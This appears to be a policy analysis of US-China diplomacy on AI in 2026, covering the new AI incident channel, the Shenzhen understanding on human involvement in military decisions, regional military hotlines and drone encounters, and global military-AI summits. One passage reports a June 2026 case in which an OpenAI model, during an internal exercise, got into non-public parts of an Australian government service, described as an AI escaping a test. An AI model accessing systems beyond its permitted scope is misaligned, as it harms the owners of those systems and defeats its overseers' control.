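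Trump then played down the subject, saying on 24 September, during Xi's state visit, that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). China's position was evidently somewhat different, because Xi called at the White House that day for AI to stay under human control (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). The summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI, but late on Friday night the White House published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue and a channel, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

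| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

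The texts are so close that officials must have negotiated them together. The obvious difference is the name "super intelligence", which Trump uses instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)), but the Chinese government still says AI.

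The difference between the two terms matters because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a program that steers a patrol boat is clearly not one. An American official who wanted to avoid discussing a drone accident through the channel could argue that it did not involve superintelligence. A Chinese official reading the Chinese text would find that harder to argue.

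### What counts as an AI incident?

An early call through the channel could prevent a dangerous response if an AI system escaped a test and entered another country's computers, which might look like a deliberate intrusion. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes such a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise. Had the service been China's, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence.

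Bessent has explained that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Almost everything else is open:

- Neither government has announced who will staff the channel, or whether anyone will answer it at night.
- There is no public threshold for an alert. A report could be due when a model escapes, when it does damage, or only when it damages something in the other country.
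- The sender has no stated duty to include particular information, and the receiver has no stated duty to reply, investigate or hold back its forces.
- Neither text mentions military incidents, either to include them or to exclude them.

The last gap matters most in East Asia. "AI incident" is broad enough to cover a drone boat that misidentifies a coast guard ship, but the two governments seem to expect defence officials to handle such a case. Bessent talks about models, economic officials negotiated the channel, and the two governments agreed separately in September to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

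In the hypothetical incident described earlier, the software on state A's uncrewed vessel points a radar at a ship from state B, and the ship's captain sinks the vessel. If A were the United States and B were China, American officers could call their Chinese counterparts and explain that the software had failed, but only if they knew that it had. The engineers who could tell them might work for a private company whose contacts are with the officials running the AI channel, so the explanation could be split between that channel and the military one.

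In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. He looks to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow for a model. One of their agreements, from September 1971, required immediate notice of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and of signs of interference with missile-warning systems. A duty officer could follow those criteria, but would have much less to go on with the phrase "AI incidents."

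### Shenzhen, according to each side

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, alongside the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it was their third meeting of the year. Washington had tightened its chip controls days earlier.

Three published accounts of what the United States and China agreed on AI do not match. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). China's official version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi proposed closer coordination on safety risks to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It attributes the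 proposal to Xi alone, does not present it as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that, under an understanding between the two presidents, people must always be "involved in any military decisions" by SI. He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest report of his words.

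Bessent may well be right about the conversation. China has called for human control of weapons since 2021, so Xi had no obvious reason to refuse, and readouts of leaders' meetings leave a lot out. But China published the sentence on nuclear weapons that it accepted in Lima, and this time it published something vaguer, even though Bessent's claim would have suited its diplomacy. Most likely, the presidents agreed in general terms and Bessent supplied the wording. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

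Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined the two leaders in Shenzhen for a separate declaration. The three repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. The nuclear dialogue, if it happens, would be a good place to extend the Lima sentence to early-warning software, but nobody has announced a plan to do so.

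### Testing Bessent's words on three systems

Bessent's versions differ in strength. "Any military decisions" would cover the choice of every target, while "no major military operation should be launched" without a human covers only the start of a large operation. The difference matters for three kinds of system.

A destroyer's crew might set its Aegis missile-defence system to automatic because several missiles could arrive within seconds of each other. The software then decides which ones to shoot down and when. A rule requiring human involvement in every decision would forbid this mode, and no navy would accept that. If the rule covered only major actions, it would probably allow the mode, since destroying an incoming missile hardly counts as one. But the software can misidentify what is incoming. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down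 a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Had the aircraft been Chinese, an action that looked minor and defensive when the crew switched the system on would have become a major one.

Suppose a Chinese commander sends 300 drones into the Taiwan Strait with orders to attack warships. Jamming cuts their links, and they divide the targets among themselves. The operation satisfies Bessent's later wording because a human launched it, but it fails the earlier wording because no human helped choose which ships to hit. It is also unclear whether "major" describes the whole swarm or each drone's attack, so a government could call the launch the major action and the 300 strikes details.

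An analyst using a decision-support system might approve one software-proposed target every twenty seconds. Such a system would satisfy any version of the rule because the analyst is involved in every decision, but at that pace approval is close to a formality. Requiring a minimum review time or a second source of evidence would change how the system works, but Bessent mentioned no requirement of that kind.

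| System | "Humans involved in any military decisions" | "No major operation launched without a human" |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on automatic | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Drone swarm cut off from its commander | Forbidden | Allowed if a person launched it |
| Software that proposes targets | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither country would accept the strong version, because it would rule out weapons that both already have. The weaker version would not require either to change anything. American commanders already have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Chinese Communist Party has never shown any wish to let software start a war. If the presidents did agree on the point, that is probably why it was easy.

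### Did the November round take place?

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI in or by November. On 11 November Bessent announced that the dialogue had been launched (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese summary listed neither topic. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for a meeting.

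By early December there had been no public report of a separate session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange. IANS had interpreted the White House's promise the second way in September. If the summit does count, that round of the dialogue was a discussion of AI between the two presidents, which took up part of an hour that also covered soybeans, Taiwan and Iranian oil.

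Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are likely to dominate the meeting, because the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability", and the plan could cover AI. Neither side has announced an AI text or an AI session for Miami.

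### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Experts from the two countries were discussing these questions long before the governments were. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Its best-known participants were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general and then president of Brookings. Among other subjects, the participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how closely humans should supervise those weapons. Later participants included Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023.

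The most practical product was a shared glossary of AI terms. Negotiators need agreed translations of terms such as "human control", "autonomy" and "incident" before they can write rules that use them. The governments do not appear to have learned from this, since in 2026 they could not agree on a name for the technology.

It is hard to establish how much else reached the official talks. The dialogue worked on human control of weapons for years before Lima, and its members had good access to both governments, so it would be surprising if none of their work had reached the people who prepared the nuclear sentence. But the United States had made its own commitment on nuclear decisions in 2022, so the idea need not have come from the experts, and neither government has publicly credited them with it. The safest conclusion is that the dialogue gave officials some ready-made language and a sense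 of what the other side could accept.

Brookings is still involved, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion there in October. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested that the official dialogue start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. For example, the two governments could describe a past failure that is already public and say whether they would have wanted a call about it. That would give them a working definition of an incident.

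### A habit of talking, or only talk?

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. This is the best argument for what the two governments have done. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and can tell an unusual message from a routine one. Analysts similarly told CBS News that the September summit was valuable for its working groups, even though it produced no breakthrough. Vague agreements are also quicker to reach. A treaty that properly defined an autonomous weapon would take years, if the two countries could agree on one at all, and AI will keep developing in the meantime.

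The lack of verification matters little for the incident channel, which is a confidence-building measure and limits no weapons. It matters more for the Shenzhen understanding, which supposedly restricts how armed forces use AI. If neither country could tell whether a human controlled the other's drones, or inspect them to find out, neither would have a reason to hold back its own drones because of Bessent's interview.

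Either side can also walk away from talks. Davenport records that China broke off nuclear risk talks with the United States in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Geneva dialogue lapsed after a single round when the American government changed. Foreign ministries would probably struggle to plan around Trump's position on AI. He opposed new guardrails in September 2026 and favoured minimum ones in November, but on the same day in November he also promised not to allow strong regulation of SI.

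So far there is little evidence that the two countries have formed a habit of talking about military AI. Three presidential meetings in seven months have kept the subject on the agenda despite disputes over chips. But to help in a crisis, the habit has to exist among the officials who would be on duty when a drone went missing, and their only announced talks have been one round in Geneva and part of a trade meeting in New York. A regular monthly call to test the channel would do more to build that habit than another summit statement.

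### The governments outside the room

East Asia's other governments mostly benefit if the United States and China get along. A clash between American and Chinese drones would probably happen near Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines, and anything that helped contain it would protect people there without requiring them to give anything up. ASEAN states also find it easier to work with both powers when the two are talking to each other. If the United States and China ever published an agreed sentence on human control, ASEAN could propose the same sentence to the ADMM-Plus, where both would find it awkward to object.

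US allies lose any say over what the words in a US-China agreement mean. Liu predicts that allies may hear about such bargains only afterwards, and worry that the two leaders are settling technology and regional security issues without consulting them. Japan has particular reason to care about the meaning of "major military actions", because some of its destroyers also carry Aegis and an American promise about automatic modes would affect their crews too. South Korea would face a similar problem with any limit on the software that tracks North Korean missiles.

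Taiwan is more exposed than anyone to a US-China deal on military AI. In May, Trump discussed arms sales to the island with Xi, despite a longstanding US assurance to Taiwan that it would not do so, and called a pending package worth at least $12 billion "a very good negotiating chip". If the US government is willing to bargain over these weapons, it might also bargain over the rules for using them. Taiwan expects to rely on drones that keep working under jamming, so strict limits on autonomy would hurt it more than they would hurt China, which has far more of other weapons and forces.

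For Southeast Asian states, the main loss is that they may not be told about incidents that affect them, because the incident channel connects only the United States and China. If a Chinese drone boat rammed a Philippine one, or an American model got into a Singaporean port's computers, neither text would require anyone to notify the Philippines or Singapore. The health-statistics incident similarly affected Australia, an American ally that is not part of the channel. A modest first step toward opening the channel to others could be a promise to pass on any alert that concerns a third country's territory or networks.

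### The five tests

| Test | Nuclear statement (Lima, 2024) | AI dialogue and incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Understanding on military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals members? | The two largest; not Taiwan, Russia or North Korea | Same | Same, if China accepts it |
| Is it binding? | No | No | No; only an oral account from one side |
| Is it precise? | On the final decision, but not on early warning | No; "incident" is undefined | No; "major" and "involved" are undefined |
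| Does anyone check compliance? | No | No | No |
| Has it worked under strain? | No known test | No known use | No known test |

The oldest and narrowest of the agreements between the United States and China on military AI is also the strongest, because both governments published the same wording and an outsider could recognise a clear breach. All of the agreements improve on the membership of the ASEAN defence ministers' statement by including both countries.

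The first serious strain on the AI dialogue may come from Taiwan. In May, Trump was holding back the arms package for Taiwan and said his decision depended on China. If he approves it, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue on the same grounds it gave for ending the nuclear talks in 2024.

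## Do the region's military hotlines and encounter rules work in a crisis?

If an American drone went missing near Taiwan, officers could try older channels besides the new AI incident channel. The United States and China have held military talks on maritime safety since 1998 and have had a defence telephone link since 2008, and other governments in the region have similar arrangements. Captains and pilots seem to follow the encounter rules most of the time. Senior officials are much harder to reach, and in several serious crises since 2001 one side tried to call and the other did not answer. Most of these arrangements also assume that someone is on board to answer a radio.

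| Instrument | Who is in contact | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China maritime consultation agreement, or MMCA (1998) | Delegations led by an admiral or general | Past encounters and safety at sea | No live communication |
| US–China defence telephone link (2008) | Ministers and senior commanders, by appointment | Any defence matter | No duty to take a call |
| US–China rules of behaviour (2014, air annex 2015) | Captains and pilots | Meetings of naval ships and military aircraft | Coast guards |
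| China–Japan mechanism (2018, hotline 2023) | Defence officials, captains and pilots | Meetings of naval ships and military aircraft | Coast guards |
| Inter-Korean lines | Liaison officers | Any message | No answer from North Korea since April 2023 |
| Inter-Korean military agreement (2018) | Units near the border | Buffer zones, no-fly zones, warnings | Collapsed in 2023–24 |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, or CUES (2014) | Naval captains and aircrews | Signals and safe manoeuvres | Coast guards |
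| ASEAN air-encounter guidelines (2018) | Military pilots | Radio contact and safe distance | Voluntary |

### How the American and Chinese channels work

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), does little more than set up meetings. Delegations led by an admiral or general meet once a year for two or three days. Working groups of experts study particular topics, and the two sides can agree to hold a special meeting on a specific concern. The MMCA includes no hotline and no rules on how close ships may come. A side that cannot attend a meeting need only give written notice, and either side can end the agreement with three months' notice.

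The defence telephone link connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry, but one side has to request a call and wait for the other to accept. That may be fine for ministers who want to discuss an upcoming exercise, but it is no help to a captain who has two minutes to decide whether to fire.

China and the United States agreed on rules of behaviour for military encounters after a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft on 19 August 2014, about 220 nautical miles east of Hainan, the island province in southern China. By the Pentagon's account, the fighter brought its wingtip within 20 feet of the P-8 and then rolled over the top of it. The Chinese government replied that its pilot had kept a safe distance, according to MarineLink. In *MOUs*, Dutton (2015) credits the incident with spurring the American government to get results before a summit that November. The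 two defence ministries signed the rules that month, along with a second memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. The second encourages each side to let the other observe its exercises, but only voluntarily (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014).

An annex on meetings between aircraft followed in September 2015. Under its rules, as Tordesillas (2015) describes them in *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war*, pilots should identify themselves and explain their intentions by radio in English, and avoid insults and rude gestures. The commander who starts an intercept should keep a safe distance, and the crew of the other aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Neither side should aim lasers that could injure people. The annex does not give the safe distance in metres, because it depends on the circumstances, so a fighter pilot, often an inexperienced one, has to judge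 it in seconds.

The rules are not legally binding, and pilots need to follow the air annex only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2015). The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) identifies a more basic problem, which is that many of these encounters are deliberate. China objects to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and sends ships and aircraft to challenge it. The United States considers the surveillance lawful. Rules for avoiding accidents can make these intercepts safer, but they cannot settle the dispute over the surveillance itself.

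The last channel is the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, in which defence officials discuss how the two militaries should contact each other in an emergency. The group has no emergency line of its own. The Pentagon calls its meetings annual, but the one in November 2026 was only the fourth since 2020.

### China and Japan, and the two Koreas

Japan and China took eleven years to agree on their Maritime and Aerial Communication Mechanism, which started in June 2018. The talks were delayed by a dispute over whether it should cover the waters and airspace around the Senkaku Islands, and the two governments finally left its geographic scope undefined. The mechanism provides for yearly meetings, direct radio contact between ships and aircraft, and a hotline between defence officials. The hotline did not open until March 2023, and the two defence ministers first used it that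 May. The mechanism does not cover coast guards, which do most of the patrolling around the islands.

While Japan and China were still negotiating the mechanism, Ross (2015) predicted that it would improve matters only marginally because it contained no political commitment to refrain from provocation. Ross also worried that Japan might hesitate to respond to Chinese incursions because others would expect it to use the mechanism and avoid escalation. That worry looks exaggerated, since Japan has continued to send ships and fighters.

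North and South Korea have a civilian liaison line at the border village of Panmunjom and military lines near the east and west coasts. When these lines work, liaison officers make routine calls each morning and afternoon, so an unanswered call is a warning. This is an advantage over a hotline that ministers use once a year.

The inter-Korean military agreement of 19 September 2018 went much further than anything between the United States and China. It banned live artillery practice within five kilometres of the border, created buffer zones at sea, and set no-fly zones for each type of aircraft. Drones had to stay 15 kilometres from the border in the east and 10 in the west. Units that met at sea or on land were to give two spoken warnings and fire two rounds of warning shots before taking military action. Each side removed 11 guard posts (one was disarmed and kept as a relic), and in December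 2018 soldiers from each side crossed the border to inspect the other's work.

South Korea counted 17 clear violations by the North of the 2018 inter-Korean military agreement up to the end of 2022, 15 of them in that year. In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, and South Korea suspended the agreement's no-fly zones to watch the border more closely. North Korea abandoned the agreement the next day. South Korea followed in June 2024, after the North had floated balloons full of rubbish across the border. President Lee Jae Myung has promised since August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step, but North Korea has shown no interest in a joint return to it.

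### Rules for many navies at once

Nearly two dozen countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) at a naval symposium in China in April 2014 (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). CUES gives captains a common set of short signals, so that a Vietnamese officer and a Chinese officer who share little English can tell each other which way they are turning. It also advises captains to avoid actions that could look like an attack, such as pointing a gun or a fire-control radar (which guides weapons) at another ship.

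The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) is voluntary and unenforced, and it covers navies but not the coast guards and fishing militias involved in most of the violence in the South China Sea. ASEAN and China agreed in 2016 to apply it there but did not extend it to their coast guards. In October 2018, ASEAN's defence ministers added guidelines for encounters between military aircraft, which their partners in the ADMM-Plus, including China and the United States, supported in principle. These guidelines are also voluntary and, much like CUES, ask for radio contact, safe separation and polite language.

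A South China Sea code of conduct could fill some of the gaps. ASEAN and China promised in 2002 to work towards one, and in 2023 they aimed to finish it by 2026. They disagreed for years over whether it should be binding, which waters it should cover, and whether China could object to exercises with outside navies. No code is known to be in force. If one is adopted, its treatment of coast guards will probably matter more than any reference to technology, because coast guards are the forces most likely to meet a drone boat near a disputed reef.

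### What happened in the crises

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island without permission. The United States blamed the pilot for flying too close, while China said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The South China Morning Post fairly treats the episode as proof of the MMCA's limits, although the agreement never promised a fast response. The agreement did help afterwards. The two sides held a special meeting that September and their third annual meeting the following April, where they identified "common ground and remaining differences", according to the U.S. Department of State (2002).

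In August 2022 China deliberately cut off several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Chinese government called the visit a violation of its sovereignty. It cancelled calls between theatre commanders (the generals and admirals in charge of a region), annual defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. The American government called this irresponsible. The MMCA talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024. The previous round had been in December 2021, according to VOV World.

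On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers, but China declined. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States, by using force, had failed to create the right atmosphere for talking. Since China had received the request and refused it, better communications equipment would not have changed the outcome.

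In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait at a distance of about 150 yards. China's defence minister replied that foreign warships should stay away if they wanted to avoid incidents. The Center for Maritime Strategy finds it ironic that Xi Jinping had once championed the rules meant to prevent such incidents. Those rules seemed to work at first, as unsafe intercepts became less frequent in the year to September 2015. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The wording of the rules had not changed, so the political climate probably explains more of the variation in intercepts than the wording does.

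Japan's most serious recent case was on 6 December 2025, when Chinese carrier-based fighters twice directed their radars at Japanese fighters near Okinawa. Japan called this dangerous. China accused the Japanese pilots of harassing a training flight that its navy had announced in advance, and released a recording of a Chinese warship notifying a Japanese warship of the training. Japan's defence minister acknowledged the message but objected that it lacked details such as the size of the training area. Japanese media reported that Japan also called China on the defence hotline and nobody answered.

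The two ships could talk, although their governments apparently could not. The Philippines had a similar problem in August 2023, when a Chinese ship used a water cannon on a boat carrying supplies to Philippine troops. The foreign ministry in Manila tried a hotline for hours without success.

North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls on 7 April 2023. It had cut the lines in June 2020, and in 2021 it restored them, cut them again and restored them again. This silence has lasted much longer, and in the meantime Kim Jong Un has declared the South a hostile foreign state. The American-led United Nations Command still has a line to the North at Panmunjom. In July 2023, after an American soldier ran across the border, the command reported that it had begun a conversation with the North Koreans. In July 2025 South Korea used that line to tell the North that it would send home six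 North Koreans whose boats had drifted south. The North did not reply, but its vessels were waiting at the right place.

Some calls between Washington and Beijing have also gone well. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley assured him that none was coming. In November 2024 China refused a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers at the ADMM-Plus because of arms sales to Taiwan, but the MMCA talks still took place that month, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea. Low-profile talks between naval officers may be more likely than ministers' meetings to continue during a dispute because cancelling them attracts less attention.

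### The memorandum of 2026

Relations between the American and Chinese militaries have improved since late 2025. Defence ministers Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun met in Malaysia on 31 October 2025 and agreed to set up direct military channels. The Watch reports that Hegseth said in early November the channels would "deconflict and de-escalate" any problems. Policy officials met in December. In July 2026, a Pentagon official called communication "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026). Around the start of September 2026, the American commander in the Pacific met General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command would lead any operation against Taiwan. 蕃新聞's *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, describes this as the first direct contact at that level in two years.

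The Chinese list of results from the Washington summit later that month, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The American list did not mention it. This reverses the usual roles, since the United States has spent two decades asking China to answer its calls. 蕃新聞 expected an early signature for that reason. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) was more cautious and found that the Chinese statement gave few details.

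The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the officials agreed on the importance of practical communication measures and discussed additional channels. In Global Times (2026), the Chinese defence ministry stressed carrying out what the presidents had agreed. Neither account announces an agreed text. Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, blamed slow progress on disagreements inside the American administration and suggested that negotiators were aiming for the Shenzhen summit. The summit took place on 19 November, but by early December there was still no public sign that a memorandum had been signed.

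Naval officers met in Shanghai that same week, from 18 to 20 November, for the annual MMCA talks. They reviewed how the two forces had applied the encounter rules during the year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese navy's summary does not mention uncrewed craft. CGTN (2025) reports that the navy's summary of the 2025 talks described officers going through typical encounters case by case. The Lightfish drone boat's encounter with a Chinese destroyer in June 2026 would have been a good case to study.

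A memorandum would be most useful if it named an officer on each side who had to answer at any hour and could confirm basic facts without waiting for a minister. Another statement that communication matters would only repeat what the two governments have already agreed several times.

### Who answers for a drone?

On 15 December 2016, the crew of the American survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover an underwater glider northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese naval vessel launched a small boat and took the glider. The American crew radioed a demand for its return. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call and sailed away with the glider. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to keep it from endangering passing ships. After talks between the two governments, China returned the glider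 on 20 December.

A crewed ship was close by to claim the glider, and the channels between the governments resolved the matter within five days. Still, the rules of behaviour, then two years old, did not prevent the seizure. Part of the difficulty is legal. Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity* explains that the United States claims sovereign immunity for its uncrewed underwater vehicles on government service, however they were launched, meaning that no other state may seize or search them. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew and commanding officer. An uncrewed boat has neither on board, so China could accept the immunity of warships and still dispute that of a drone. Private ownership can add to the doubt, as with the Lightfish, which belonged to a company.

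In January 2026 Taiwan reported that a Chinese surveillance drone had flown over Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea. Taiwanese forces broadcast radio warnings, and the drone left after several minutes. The Chinese military called the flight normal training. Taiwan's forces could not tell whether a remote operator had heard the warnings and turned the drone round or whether it was following its planned route. If it had kept coming, they would have had to decide what to do without knowing whether anybody was listening.

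A remote operator can answer a radio call if the drone relays it, and in calm conditions this may work nearly as well as having a pilot aboard. Jamming in a crisis would remove that option. A recorded message could still identify the owner, but it couldn't explain why the drone had just turned. The 2015 air annex also leaves the safe distance to the judgement of "a prudent pilot". That is reasonable for people, but software generally needs a number or some other explicit limit. Each side's engineers will choose their own limit, and the other side's pilots won't know it.

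A state is responsible for its military drones, but that helps only when everyone knows whose drone it is. In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang, and the defence ministry in Seoul said it could not confirm the claim. South Korean prosecutors later charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol with ordering the flights to provoke the North. When North Korea made a similar accusation in January 2026, the South Korean military denied involvement and investigators turned their attention to civilians. Seoul's earlier response made this denial harder to believe. Because the hotlines were not working, South Korea had to issue the denial in public, where it is harder for both sides to back down.

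### Why calls go unanswered

Many American officials think China withholds communication as leverage. If Washington values communication, withholding it is an easy way to punish an arms sale or a visit to Taiwan. The cancellations of August 2022 fit this view well, since China announced them as a response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and so does China's refusal of a ministers' meeting in 2024. Milley's calls also fit, because China was the worried side then and its general took them.

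Leverage is a weaker explanation for the first hours of the 2001 crisis, because China had suspended nothing and its officials still could not be reached. The other common explanation is the chain of command. The Communist Party controls the Chinese armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi now chairs, and commanders share authority with political officers. Anyone who takes an American call before the leadership has settled its position risks contradicting it. On this view, calls go unanswered because nobody present has permission to take them. This would also explain why ships' officers reply readily by radio, since they have standing instructions for routine exchanges.

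The third explanation is that Chinese officials distrust the purpose of these arrangements, suspecting that hotlines and encounter rules make the United States more comfortable about operating near China's coast. According to the U.S. Pacific Command, China long opposed an agreement on encounters because it implied a hostile relationship like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. An article in China-US Focus compares the US Navy to an intruder in China's courtyard and argues that rules of behaviour must not make the Navy's presence legal. The suspicion has some basis, because a rule for safe surveillance flights assumes that the flights will continue. However, China accepted such rules in 2014, and in 2026 it was China that publicised the memorandum.

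These explanations are compatible, and each seems to fit a different behavior best. Leverage best explains cancelled meetings, the chain of command best explains unanswered calls in the first hours, and distrust explains why China insists that the rules leave its legal objections intact. The distinction matters for the memorandum because giving a duty officer standing permission to answer would help with slow decisions but would not stop a government from staying silent to show its anger. It also would not help in Korea, where North Korea evidently receives some messages and has a policy of not replying to the South.

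### The five tests

| Test | US–China rules and telephone link | China–Japan mechanism | Inter-Korean agreement | CUES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals members? | Yes | Yes | Yes | China, Japan and the United States, but not North Korea or Taiwan |
| Is it binding? | No | No | Firmly worded, but each side dropped it at will | No |
| Is it precise? | On conduct, but not on distance | On radio contact, but not on area | Yes, with limits in kilometres | On signals |
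| Does anyone check compliance? | The two militaries, at yearly talks | Only the two sides, at their meetings | Soldiers inspected guard posts once, in 2018 | No |
| Has it worked under strain? | Sometimes; China declined or cancelled contact in 2022 and 2023 | Ships talked in December 2025; the hotline reportedly failed | No | Navies still use it, but dangerous encounters continue |

The inter-Korean agreement has the best scores for precision and checking, but it is the only one of the four to have collapsed. It was also the only one that restricted the armed forces much, because its no-fly zones kept South Korean drones from watching North Korean artillery. When relations broke down, each side had something to gain by leaving. A navy would gain almost nothing by abandoning CUES, because its captains would still need a way to signal their turns to other ships.

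## Which global agreements on military AI have East Asian states accepted?

None of East Asia's hotlines or encounter rules was written for AI, and ASEAN's texts on the subject set very few requirements, so a Japanese or Philippine official who wants an agreed standard for military AI has to look to global texts. Global meetings also include states that regional ones leave out, such as North Korea, which is outside the ADMM-Plus but votes in the UN General Assembly. Its votes there are some of the few positions it has recorded on military AI.

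Four global processes deal with military AI: a series of summits that South Korea helped start, a declaration led by the United States, UN General Assembly resolutions, and expert talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Only the Geneva talks could produce binding law, and in November 2026 the participating governments put off deciding whether the talks should do so.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. More than 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short, voluntary call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its war in Ukraine.

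South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with Singapore among the co-hosts. About 60 governments, including Japan and the United States, endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which was also voluntary. China attended but did not endorse it, possibly in part because a passage on nuclear weapons called for human control over both the decision to use them and the actions that inform that decision. Two months later in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted a sentence on human control that covered only the decision.

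Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ariga's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states attending signed its "Pathways to Action", a voluntary set of principles on legal compliance, human involvement and training. South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. Ariga compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state might be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep them. Some governments also hesitated because they were unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing would develop and did not want to be tied to principles that might later annoy one of them.

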